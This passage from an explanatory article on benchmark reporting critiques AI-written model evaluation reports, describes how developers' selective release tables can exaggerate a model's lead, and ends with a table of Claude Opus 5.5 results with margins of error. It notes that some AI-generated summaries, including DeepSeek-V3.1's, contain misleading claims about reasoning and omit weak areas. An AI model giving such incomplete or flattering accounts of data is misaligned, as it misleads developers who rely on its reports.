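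The report's remaining sections guess at causes: unbalanced training data, a specialized architecture, a mismatch between the model's training and the benchmark, and trouble with long contexts. The rankings contain no information about Doubao's training or design. Trouble with long contexts is also unlikely, because the average prompt length is about 880, far below Doubao's limit of 32,000 tokens whether the 880 are characters or tokens.

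The reports on QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan also attribute the models' weaknesses to training data and architecture. The same explanation is given for four models with very different results, so it explains little about any of them. The recommendations, such as adding more examples of causal reasoning to the training data, depend on these guesses, so a developer should test them experimentally before paying for new data.

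DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled its proposed causes as hypotheses, which helps. But the sections that look like plain summaries of the data contain misleading claims about reasoning and omit writing, and a reader who hasn't seen the scores has no reason to doubt them.

### Tables that developers publish at release

Developers also publish tables of results when they release a model, and these can be long. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who built the score-prediction tool BenchPress, found 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 in the Kimi K2.5 release. A long table can still be incomplete, because developers choose which benchmarks, settings and rival models to include.

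The researchers' first collection of public scores, from May 2026, covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but had scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs, or about 24 benchmarks per model. Because a few popular benchmarks appear in many tables, two models share more benchmarks on average than they would if developers had picked at random, when the average would be below two. But a reader comparing two models in a particular category may still find no shared test.

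Choosing which benchmark results to publish can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one tests both on 40 benchmarks. Its model will win about 20 by chance. If the developer publishes accurate scores for those 20 and for 5 of the losses, its model leads in 80% of the table.

Leaving out a rival model has a similar effect. Among the three invented models, E never has the highest score, but without F it would lead in coding, long documents and writing.

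Results also depend on settings. Anthropic's November 2026 launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 compared models at different effort settings. This may be reasonable if the models cost about the same to run, but the table can't show which model is better at equal effort.

Independent scores only partly correct for developers' optimism. About half of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept came from a source other than the model's developer, but some of those sources are rival developers, which include scores for competing models in their own release tables. When sources disagreed, the researchers gave priority to release announcements, so their collection may also reflect some of the developers' optimism.

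### A table that includes its evidence

A table is more trustworthy if each entry gives the comparison, the number of items, the margin of error and the date. The table below does this for Claude Opus 5.5, using the late-2026 results given earlier. The margins are rough 95% margins that treat the two models' results as independent, and item-level results would probably narrow them. The coding margin may be too small if some of the 396 attempts were repeats of the same task. The business writing margin assumes one comparison for each of the 91 tasks.

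Of the five gaps in the table, only the 8-point lead in expert knowledge is larger than its margin of error. Correcting for five comparisons would widen that margin from 6 points to about 8, so the entry includes the word "probably". The 11-point deficit in physics is the largest gap, but it is based on only 40 problems and is within its margin, so it doesn't justify calling physics a weakness.

| Area and test | Opus 5.5 | Compared with | Items | Difference and margin | Date | Fair wording |
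|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (HLE-Diamond, knowledge half) | 58% | GPT-6 Astra, 50% | 500 questions | +8 ± 6 points | October 27, 2026 | Probably stronger |
| Expert reasoning (HLE-Diamond, reasoning half) | 78% | GPT-6 Astra, 78% | 500 questions | 0 ± 5 points | October 27, 2026 | No clear difference |
| Research physics (CritPt v2, hard subset) | 61% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | 40 problems | −11 ± 21 points | October 27, 2026 | Possibly weaker, but too few problems to tell |
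| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 46% | GPT-6 Astra, 42% | 396 attempts | +4 ± 7 points | October 27, 2026 | No clear difference |
| Business writing (AA-Briefcase) | Rating of 1800 | Claude Fable 5.2, rating of 1785 | 91 tasks | Expected to win 52% ± 10 points | November 2026 | No clear difference |
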